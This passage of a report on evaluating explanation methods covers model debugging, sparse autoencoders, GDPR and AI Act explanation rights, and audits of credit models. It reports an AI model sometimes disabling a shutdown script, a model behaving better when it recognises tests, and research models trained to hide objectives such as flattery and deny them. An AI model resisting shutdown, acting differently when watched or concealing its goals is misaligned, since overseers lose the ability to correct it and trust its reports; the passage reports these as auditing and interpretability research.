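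Exploration can also reveal tasks that nobody would have specified in advance. The lender's developer might browse attributions without a set aim and notice that many rejections depend on utilisation figures that look wrong. She could then define finding such errors as a task and test whether the attributions help officers do it. She would need to test on files she had not already browsed, because reusing the cases that suggested the task would make the attributions seem more helpful than they are.

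## Model developers: finding and correcting faults

A developer debugging a model may want to know whether it has a fault, what causes the fault, or how to correct it. Each task needs its own measure of success, and an explanation that helps with one may be useless for another.

### One leak, three tasks

Suppose a test team plants a data leak in the lender's model by training it on information the lender won't have when it scores a new applicant. One of the inputs is a "contact code" for the last letter the lender sent each customer. The team exports past borrowers' records after their loans have ended. By then, staff have set the code to "collections" for most of those who stopped paying, so the model learns to rely on it. New applicants have never received a letter, so their code is always blank.

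Detection means deciding whether a model has a fault. The team can build ten models with the leak and ten without, then count a developer's hits (faulty models flagged) and false alarms (sound models flagged). Both counts are needed because a developer who flagged every model would get the top score on hits alone. For example, a developer who flags nine faulty models and six sound ones is right about 13 of the 20, while a developer who flags seven faulty models and only one sound model is right about 16, despite missing more leaks.

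To locate the fault, the developer has to name its underlying cause, which is the date of the export and not just the contact code. If she only deletes the code, the leak may remain in another input, such as addresses that debt collectors have updated. The team can record how many of the affected inputs she finds, how many unaffected ones she wrongly flags and how long she takes.

The test of a repair is how the model performs after retraining, which the model-improvement measure of Kenny and colleagues scores. The result depends heavily on the test data. Suppose the leaky model correctly predicts 97% of past loans from the records as exported, but only 78% once the team restores each record to its state on the day of the application. A model trained without the leak correctly predicts 84% in both tests. The correct repair then lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points on the first test and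 raises it by 6 on the second. The team should also check whether the repair made the model worse elsewhere, such as for applicants with short histories.

A developer can succeed at one task without the others. Retraining on correctly dated records would remove the leak even if she never learned which inputs contained the leaked information. She might also detect the leak without an explanation, because 97% accuracy is suspiciously high for a model that predicts default. For a fair comparison, the group without explanations must therefore see the accuracy figure too.

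### Planted faults in image models

Much of the experimental work uses image models, for which a feature attribution can be a heat map over the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 attribution methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, produced heat maps close to one that emphasised the background, with similarities from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

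The same methods failed on a different fault. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, then compared each mislabelled picture's heat map with the heat map for the same picture from a model trained on the right label. The similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would have had little chance of noticing the wrong labels from the heat maps.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a sound one. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but when asked why, they overwhelmingly cited its predictions. Without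 that question, the researchers might have attributed the rejections to the heat maps.

The researchers in these tests already knew that the background was the problem, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a signal to one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

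Heat maps generally highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the model didn't. On the dog photographs, heat maps from the simplest gradient method matched the tag with a similarity of 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. A developer who trusted them would have correctly flagged the faulty model but also wrongly flagged the sound one. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur. When the researchers looked only at pictures without the signal, as a developer who didn't know about it might, no method they tested conclusively revealed the fault.

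Adebayo and colleagues studied 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
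| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores still lowered its median rating by a point, which suggests some unease. People shown influential training examples were equally lukewarm about every model, so their lower rating of the faulty one isn't evidence that they noticed a fault.

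TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen, so someone must already suspect a fault before TCAV can confirm it. The lender's developer can more easily notice a fault she didn't suspect, because her model's inputs have names. A contact code at the top of a list of average attributions looks odd even to someone who wasn't looking for it. A leak spread thinly over thirty inputs would be harder to notice, like the blurred background.

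*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge. Sparse autoencoders have shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted, particularly if the spurious feature is simple, but they often find nothing when the data differ from the model's training data.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers plant faults because they need to know the right answer. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that the model must verifiably learn the planted rule, or "decoy", but the altered data should still look natural. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the easiest way to make sure that a model learns a decoy is to make it implausibly reliable, such as by putting a sky behind every bird.

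Natural faults often have complications that a planted stripe does not. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner type carries some real information about fractures, and a model corrected to ignore it could be less accurate there. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods of correcting such faults on both synthetic and real data, when examples are few and spurious correlations are strong.

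A method that fails on planted faults may still work on natural ones, because experience can help people with natural faults but not with invented ones. A credit analyst may have seen late exports before, while nobody has seen a meaningful vertical stripe on an X-ray. When natural faults involve weak or partly legitimate signals, planted faults are plausibly easier, so a method that fails on the planted ones would fail on the natural ones too. The lender could avoid some of this uncertainty by recreating faults it has found in its own earlier models.

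Tests with planted faults can also be too easy if they show people the affected cases. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* stresses that the usefulness of local explanations depends on which cases people examine. If a fault affects 2% of applications, a developer who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing an affected case. A study that gives her five affected cases provides little evidence of whether she would have found them herself.

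### Nurses who repaired a diabetes model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare professionals to repair a model that predicted diabetes from eight measurements. The model was trained on the records of 768 women, which had known problems, including an abnormal number of zeros. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from about 80% by editing the training data. They could drop inputs, limit the range of values or choose automatic corrections. They could also retrain the model as often as they liked and finish with the best version.

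Each participant used one of three dashboards. The data dashboard showed the distribution and quality of the training data. The model dashboard showed SHAP importance scores and rules from a surrogate model. The combined dashboard showed everything. With the combined dashboard, 88.8% of participants improved the model, compared with 59.25% for the data dashboard and 40% for the model dashboard. The difference between the data and model dashboard groups was not statistically significant.

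Bhattacharya and colleagues report Mann-Whitney U statistics, which can be converted into an effect size. A randomly chosen user of the combined dashboard gets a more accurate model than a randomly chosen user of the model dashboard about 78% of the time, and than a randomly chosen user of the data dashboard about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. These differences are substantial, but they are based on participants' ranks and don't show how many points of accuracy participants gained.

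Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The percentages 59.25 and 40 correspond to 16 of 27 people and 10 of 25, but the paper lists 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group, so two numbers may have been swapped. The paper reports U = 142.5 and p = 0.004 for the comparison between the combined dashboard and the data dashboard. With the listed group sizes, that U corresponds to a p of about 0.04, or about 0.02 if the sizes are swapped. Neither is significant at the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0167. The combined dashboard's advantage over the model dashboard is significant with either group size, so that result is more reliable.

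The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much participants would have improved by trial and error. Participants were scored on the test accuracy they watched as they worked, and choosing the best of many attempts on the same test data tends to overstate the improvement. If a fifth of the records were in the test set, one more correct prediction would add 0.65 percentage points. Participants could also exclude some patients from the training data, such as those over 80, which might raise overall accuracy while making predictions for old people worse. A full test of repair would use new data and report accuracy separately for such groups.

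Dropout may also have affected the results. Bhattacharya and colleagues excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for leaving questions or tasks unfinished, and the combined group ended up the smallest, with 18 people. Its members also reported a significantly higher workload. If more people gave up on the busier dashboard, those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

The participants were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, not developers, but their task was to improve a model, so the right measure was the model's performance after retraining. Researchers who chose measures by job title might have treated them as clinicians and measured how far they trusted the model's advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues also measured trust and understanding, and found no significant difference between the dashboards in either.

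Repairing a model may also require knowledge of the field. In interviews with 30 further healthcare professionals, one said that the many zeros made her group suspect the system rather than the patients. Sixteen of the 30 found explanations that covered only the model insufficient, and some saw the accuracy rise without understanding why. Similarly, a loan officer might recognise at once that staff set the contact code to "collections" only after a borrower stops paying, while the developer who built the model might not.

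### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The developer of a large language model has no list of named inputs to read. The named features of a sparse autoencoder could serve a similar purpose. If a feature caused a fault, the developer could try turning it down. Researchers call this steering, and they can use it to test whether a feature has the effect its label describes.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model with 500 concepts. For detection, each method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. The detection score is the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the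 instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of finetuning) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
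| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the model's internal activity over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Using labelled examples to choose a better feature raised the autoencoder's detection score to roughly that of counting words, but did not improve steering. A feature can therefore be a good sign that a concept is present without being useful for changing it, which is another reason to measure detection and repair separately.

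Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up by matching features to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts. On several of the forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score Wu and colleagues had reported, though it remained below prompting.

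This is a real improvement, but the comparison makes autoencoders look somewhat better than they are. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved when it used them. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run it on the same concepts. They think of steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

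Other detection results were also disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. As a result, the team made fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that classifiers built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions.

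### The turn to tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with few active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team says it now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody could say what a smaller but still substantial error meant for any use of the method. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false.

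The team now wants each project to have a "North Star", the real goal, and a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it. Researchers should start with the methods that take the least effort. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This confirmed the cause without the team having to look inside the model.

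Looking inside the model also helped Anthropic test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from its internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than simpler steering methods here. Before concluding that the tests had missed this behaviour, researchers would have to rule out that the intervention itself caused it.

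The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovery. For example, they have helped researchers extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for it and using simpler tools. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments make a similar distinction between known and unknown signals. Autoencoders have mostly done worse than other methods when the concept was given in advance, but those comparisons are little evidence of how useful autoencoders are to a developer who doesn't know what is wrong.

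Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. The DeepMind team acknowledges that proxy tasks have their own dangers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team is also wary of models built for an experiment, because they may have quirks that the most advanced models lack.

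### The case for understanding without a set task

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer had never thought to question. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he prefers knowledge of why a method works to evidence that it works today.

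Gao still uses measurement. One of his tests replaces a feature's real activity with the activity that its explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees progress on those. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though only in models it trained to be sparse.

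A critic replied that full understanding is unattainable, because no one can rule out a hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would invalidate the answer. Others, by contrast, objected to the pragmatic approach. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more modest example, in which the discovery of "induction heads", a mechanism inside language models, later led to better designs for another type of model.

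The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do, and advises them to look for a task after a few weeks. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research aimed at scientific understanding, which seems right as long as nobody claims that the results help developers. Gao does make such a claim with his debugger comparison. Researchers could test it by planting faults in one of his small sparse models, giving half of a group of developers the account of the model's internal workings, and seeing whether they find the faults sooner than the other half.

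## Auditors and regulators: testing claims about a model

An auditor has to judge a claim that someone else has made, such as a lender's claim that its model does not use applicants' sex, whereas a developer looking for faults can follow any lead. An explanation helps the auditor if it makes the verdict more likely to be correct or reduces the work needed to reach a correct one. Measuring either benefit requires a claim precise enough to be true or false.

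### What makes a verdict correct

The claim about sex can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it is false if changing only an applicant's recorded sex ever changes the score. On the broad reading, it is false if the lender rejects men and women with the same ability to repay at different rates.

To test the narrow claim, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex. If the model always gives the same score to the same application, one pair with different scores refutes the claim. Equal scores can't prove it, however many pairs the auditor tests. If sex matters in a fraction q of applications, the chance that n random pairs all have equal scores is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 299 random pairs that all have equal scores, the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence that sex matters in 1% or more of applications. Ruling out 0.1% or more would take 2,995 pairs. If the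 auditor can read the scoring code and sees that it never receives the applicant's sex, there is no need to test pairs.

An explanation can reduce the number of cases the auditor needs to test. Suppose applicants with short histories make up 5% of all applicants, and sex affects the scores of one in five of them and of nobody else. Sex then affects the score in 1% of applications. If the auditor uses an explanation to focus on short histories, 14 pairs give him a better than 95% chance of finding the effect. If the explanation is misleading, he wastes only those 14 pairs, as long as he still runs the random ones. If he skips the random pairs because he trusts the explanation, he might clear a false claim.

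Testing the broad claim requires more data. If the lender rejects 30% of men and 35% of comparable women, the auditor needs about 1,400 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 of each, he would miss it about four times in five. A lender that hands over few records is likely to pass a test that looks for a significant difference. The auditor can avoid this by requiring the lender to show that the gap is smaller than a stated margin, which is harder to do with few records. He also needs a measure of ability to repay that doesn't come from the model, and repayment records can't provide one for rejected applicants.

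The two possible errors are rarely equally harmful. If the auditor clears a false claim, the lender goes on refusing women unfairly, whereas rejecting a true claim may lead the lender to spend months rebuilding a sound model. If clearing a false claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the auditor should reject the claim whenever the probability that it is false exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A court deciding on a fine might weigh the errors differently and reach the opposite verdict on the same evidence.

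### The right to an explanation of a credit score

Legal claims such as "our explanations comply with data protection law" are harder to test, because someone first has to decide what the law requires. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

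The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The full judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, describes a striking mismatch. The company told the customer, whom the Court calls CK, that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to her refusal. An Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to reveal, and the expert listed four items:

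1. the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual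 explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual profile differed from the one it had disclosed.

The Court's own summaries differ on what the company must explain. In the English text of one paragraph, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The non-binding press release adds "and how they have been used". A list of inputs would satisfy the narrower wording, but it would probably fail under the final ruling because a list hardly explains a procedure. The ruling doesn't specify how much more the company must add.

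The judges in Vienna had also asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can verify it. The Court of Justice required an explanation of what the company had actually done, but did not set out a way for CK to check it herself. Her right to check that her own data are correct comes from another part of Article 15. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator might therefore examine the whole formula even if the applicant receives only a short explanation.

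### Two tests for the same article

An auditor deciding whether the lender's explanations satisfy Article 15(1)(h) could defend at least two tests. One is based on the purpose of the right, which according to the Court is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The other is based on the requirement that the explanation describe the procedure actually applied.

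| | Contest test | Procedure test |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the explanation | Rejected applicants | Trained examiners |
| Task | Decide whether an error in the file is grounds for contesting the rejection | Predict the model's decisions on altered versions of the application |
| Correct answer | Whether correcting the file reverses the rejection | The model's actual decision |
| Measure | Share of applicants who decide correctly | Share of decisions that examiners predict correctly |
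| Method it favours | A short counterfactual | A set of rules or a full scoring table |

The four-factor case shows how the results can differ. The applicant's score of 9.5 comes from the delinquency (3), the inquiries (2.5) and the combination of short history and high utilisation (4). Suppose the lender rejects anyone who scores above 6. If her utilisation had been low, her score would have been 5.5 and the lender would have accepted her.

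She can learn this from a one-sentence counterfactual. If a clerk mistyped her utilisation, she learns that the mistake decided her case and that she should contest it. The sentence could still fail an applicant whose file has two errors. If the delinquency and the inquiries are both wrong, correcting them lowers the score to 4, but she can't learn that from the counterfactual about utilisation.

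In the procedure test, the examiner has to predict the decision for all 16 combinations of the four factors. The counterfactual shows the decision for only two of them, the applicant's actual case and the same case with low utilisation. A rule covers all 16: the lender rejects people who have a short history and high utilisation, plus a delinquency or several recent inquiries. An applicant could read that four-factor rule too, but a rule with forty factors might run to several pages, and the Court has held that a detailed description of every step is not concise enough.

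The same explanation can therefore pass one test and fail the other, and lawyers could use the judgment to defend either result. The lender could try to pass both tests by sending the applicant a counterfactual and the authority a scoring table. The auditor should then also check that each counterfactual follows from the table, because otherwise the lender could satisfy the authority with an accurate table and still mislead its applicants.

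### What the AI Act requires now

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively.

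Neither article prescribes an explanation method. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček et al., 2025) notes that scholars dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods. An auditor could test compliance with Article 13 by reading the system's instructions or by measuring whether loan officers interpret scores correctly. If the instructions are excellent but nobody reads them, the lender would pass only the first test.

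These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the article applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. It lets people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system demand an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The organisation must explain the main basis for its decision and "the role of the AI system" in reaching it.

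But it is uncertain how much effect the article has before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The text allows two readings. A rejected applicant could argue that she can use her right today because Annex III already lists credit scoring. The lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

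Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, Article 86 matters most when a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. Enforcement is less clear than for other duties. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed provisions, but the list does not include Article 86. Member states must set the penalties for other breaches, and applicants can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems.

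A feature attribution explains the score but not what the officer did with it, so assessing "the role of the AI system" also requires a different kind of evidence. If the lender claims that the score is only one consideration among several, the auditor could give officers the same files with different scores and count how often their decisions change. If officers nearly always followed the score, the claim would be misleading even if every attribution were faithful.

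### What must hold before anyone can judge compliance

Krutský and colleagues offer a way to choose an explanation method under the Act. They link four roles to purposes, and those purposes to desirable properties of explanations. For an auditor who checks compliance, they stress "verifiability", which they define as how well an explanation can be compared with prior expert knowledge.

This property is useful for testing the claim that a model reasons as experts do, but less useful for the claim about sex. An explanation that mentions only delinquencies and utilisation would agree perfectly with a credit expert's knowledge but could still be false. Krutský and colleagues treat faithfulness as essential for every purpose, and the auditor depends on it more here. They also allow each role to have several purposes, so the auditor has to specify his claim first.

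Zhang and colleagues apply their dependency graphs to the kind of legal audit that a system must pass before it can go on the market. The end goals are legal compliance and informed consent. Both depend on properties of the AI system, including fairness, privacy, robustness, security and safety, performance, and the ability to generalise to new data. They argue that the system must have these properties before either goal can be met.

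They add three conditions that underlie all the system properties. Explanations must be accessible and understandable, and the explanation method must help the auditor learn about the system, which they call "discovery". They justify these conditions by assuming that the auditor relies on explanations for evidence. An auditor with enough records can measure rejection rates for men and women without any explanation, so the conditions don't apply to every audit.

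The arrows in this graph can also mislead if one reads them as steps towards a verdict. A system must be fair to comply with a law that requires fairness, but an auditor can judge compliance even if the system is unfair, because that finding shows that it does not comply. The auditor first needs reliable evidence about whether the system is fair.

Zhang and colleagues found that the faithfulness, accessibility and robustness of explanations, and their ability to detect bias, can be formally defined and measured. Most of the system properties also have established measures, but these do not involve explanations. Researchers have hardly explored what explanations can show about these system properties, as with security and safety in the oversight case. Fairness is the main exception, because earlier work had mapped explanation methods to formal definitions of it.

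The lender's auditor could therefore use established measures to test whether the model is accurate or robust, and use explanations for questions those measures leave open, such as which inputs act as proxies for sex. Zhang and colleagues also want regulators to work with researchers on the minimum that the law requires, and they want audit reports to state the assumptions, limitations and evidence behind each claim. Such a report would at least show whether the auditor had used the contest test or the procedure test.

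### Audits with a known answer

Guo and colleagues tested whether explanations improve auditors' verdicts. They trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and one on harmless ones, and picked one at random for each test prompt. The auditor had to decide from the prompt and the model's continuation whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments.

The auditor was itself a language model, Qwen3-14B. In some conditions it also received descriptions of one to five features that a sparse autoencoder had identified as most important in the model's internal activity. Guo and colleagues compared the auditor's accuracy with and without these descriptions. They also calculated how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same information.

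The benefit for the ideal reasoner levelled off at three features, which already offered about 96% of the benefit possible from any information about the case. The simulated auditor gained much less. Its accuracy did not measurably improve with one or two features, and it rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05).

Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor failed to extract much of the available information, and that training might help. The ideal benchmark also has a limit as a guide to design. By that benchmark, three features are enough because the other two are redundant, yet the auditor's gain doubled when those two were added, so redundant information may still help a fallible reader.

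Several details make the result hard to apply to real audits. The same language model wrote the feature descriptions and judged from them, so they may have been easier for it to interpret than for a person. The judge had to say whether the audited model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as whether that model's training data contained toxic comments. Only the instructions that included features described the judge as a security analyst, but that wording probably doesn't explain the gain, because the judge did no better with one or two features.

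A gain of 0.04 may also understate what an auditor could achieve, because each verdict rested on a single text, and a real auditor can question the same model many times. Suppose an auditor's accuracy on one text rises from 55% to 59%. If his errors are independent and equally common for both kinds of model, the accuracy of a majority vote over 101 texts rises from about 84% to 97%. More texts won't help if he makes the same mistake on every one.

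An exercise with human auditors inspired the simulation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim. The aim was to behave in whatever way it predicted reward models, which score a model's answers during training, would rate highly, even where those ratings were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing the aim.

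Three of the four teams found it. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The team that failed could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, without access to its internal workings or training data. This limited access may explain the failure, but only one team worked under it, so its members' skill or luck could also be the reason.

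Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams investigated the same model, so the exercise shows little about how well they would find other hidden aims. No team investigated a sound model, so the exercise could not measure how often they would wrongly accuse one, which would matter a great deal to the lender.

*AuditBench* (2026) covers many more models, 56 in all. Each was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly opposing AI regulation, and trained not to admit it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools, and the researchers compared how often it identified the behaviour with each set.

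Tools that did well on their own often failed to make the agent more successful. The agent did best with tools that used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped in some cases, but less. The training method also mattered a great deal. Models that learned a behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that learned it from documents describing it.

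A tool can produce the right clue among fifty irrelevant ones, and an investigator then has to recognise it and decide what to test next. Scoring the tool alone does not measure those steps. Human auditors may be better or worse at them than the agent, so *AuditBench* does not show which tools would help people. It does give the lender's auditor a reason to doubt a vendor's claim that a tool detects hidden behaviour 90% of the time, if nobody has measured how often auditors who use the tool reach the right verdict.

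### When the audited party supplies the explanation

A developer debugging her own model is worse off if an explanation is wrong, so she has an incentive to make it accurate. A lender under audit benefits from a favourable verdict whether or not its claim about the model is true. It may also choose the model, the explanation method and the cases that the auditor sees.

The relevant measurements differ for a developer and an auditor. Suppose an explanation method reveals the use of a banned attribute in 95 of 100 faulty models that researchers picked at random. The developer can take this as a fair estimate of her own chances. The five failures matter more to the auditor, because the lender did not pick its model and method at random, so its chance of a failure may be higher than 5%. Even without intending to deceive him, the lender's staff may end up with an approach that misses the problem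 if they keep the one that has raised the fewest awkward questions.

Auditors need explanations that resist manipulation, meaning that a false claim rarely passes even when the party supplying the explanation wants it to. An explanation method that is faithful on ordinary cases may still fail this requirement. To test for it, researchers could give one group a faulty model and an incentive to get it approved, and have that group explain the model to auditors. A neutral party would explain the same model to other auditors, and the researchers would compare how often each set of auditors approved it. *AuditBench* covers part of this test because its models hide their behaviour, but the researchers who supplied the tools wanted the auditing agent to succeed.

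An explanation that is faithful to the wrong model doesn't help the auditor either. In the Austrian case, a perfectly accurate explanation of the "equal weighting" score would have revealed nothing about the profile behind the decision to refuse CK. The lender's auditor should therefore confirm that the model he examines is the one that scores applicants, for instance by running stored applications through it and comparing the results with the scores on record. He is also safer if he chooses the cases himself, once the lender can no longer change the model, and computes the explanations on his own equipment.

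The law gives some auditors more protection than others against being misled. Under the AI Act, companies risk fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover if they give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a "notified body", an organisation that a government designates to assess high-risk systems. A consultant hired by a lender for a voluntary audit has no such protection. The consultant may also hope to be hired again, which is a reason to be less thorough.

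An auditor can limit the damage by using the lender's explanations to decide where to look and basing his verdict on tests the lender does not control. If an explanation points to applicants with short histories, he can submit his own pairs of applications and see whether their scores differ. If it suggests that sex plays no part, he should still run the 299 random pairs.

A cooperating developer can usually skip these precautions, but not always. If she asks a language model to explain its own behaviour, the model may be concealing something, as the models in *AuditBench* were. She then needs evidence that does not depend on the model's answers, even though everyone on her team wants to know the truth.

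## Decision makers and the people they decide about

A loan officer and a rejected applicant both count as "end users" of the lender's model, because neither built it and both have to deal with its output. But the officer judges hundreds of other people's applications and can overturn a rejection, so she needs to know when to override the model. The applicant sees a single result that she can't overturn. She may want to change her circumstances so that she qualifies, or to contest a decision she believes is wrong.

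The officer succeeds if she shows appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy may not show how well she does this. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases. One officer follows it every time, so she is right 80 times. Another follows it in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right and rejects it in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, so she is also right 80 times. The first officer needs help spotting the model's errors, while the second would gain as much from following correct advice more often as from catching more errors. The lender therefore has to record both the share of correct advice each officer follows and the share of wrong advice she rejects, as it does under its two-part requirement for disputed rejections.

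An explanation succeeds for an applicant who wants to qualify for a loan if she acts on it and gets the loan. If she wants to contest the decision instead, the explanation succeeds when she gets a mistake corrected, or when she learns that there is none and avoids the effort of contesting the decision.

### What the pooled experiments say about explanations

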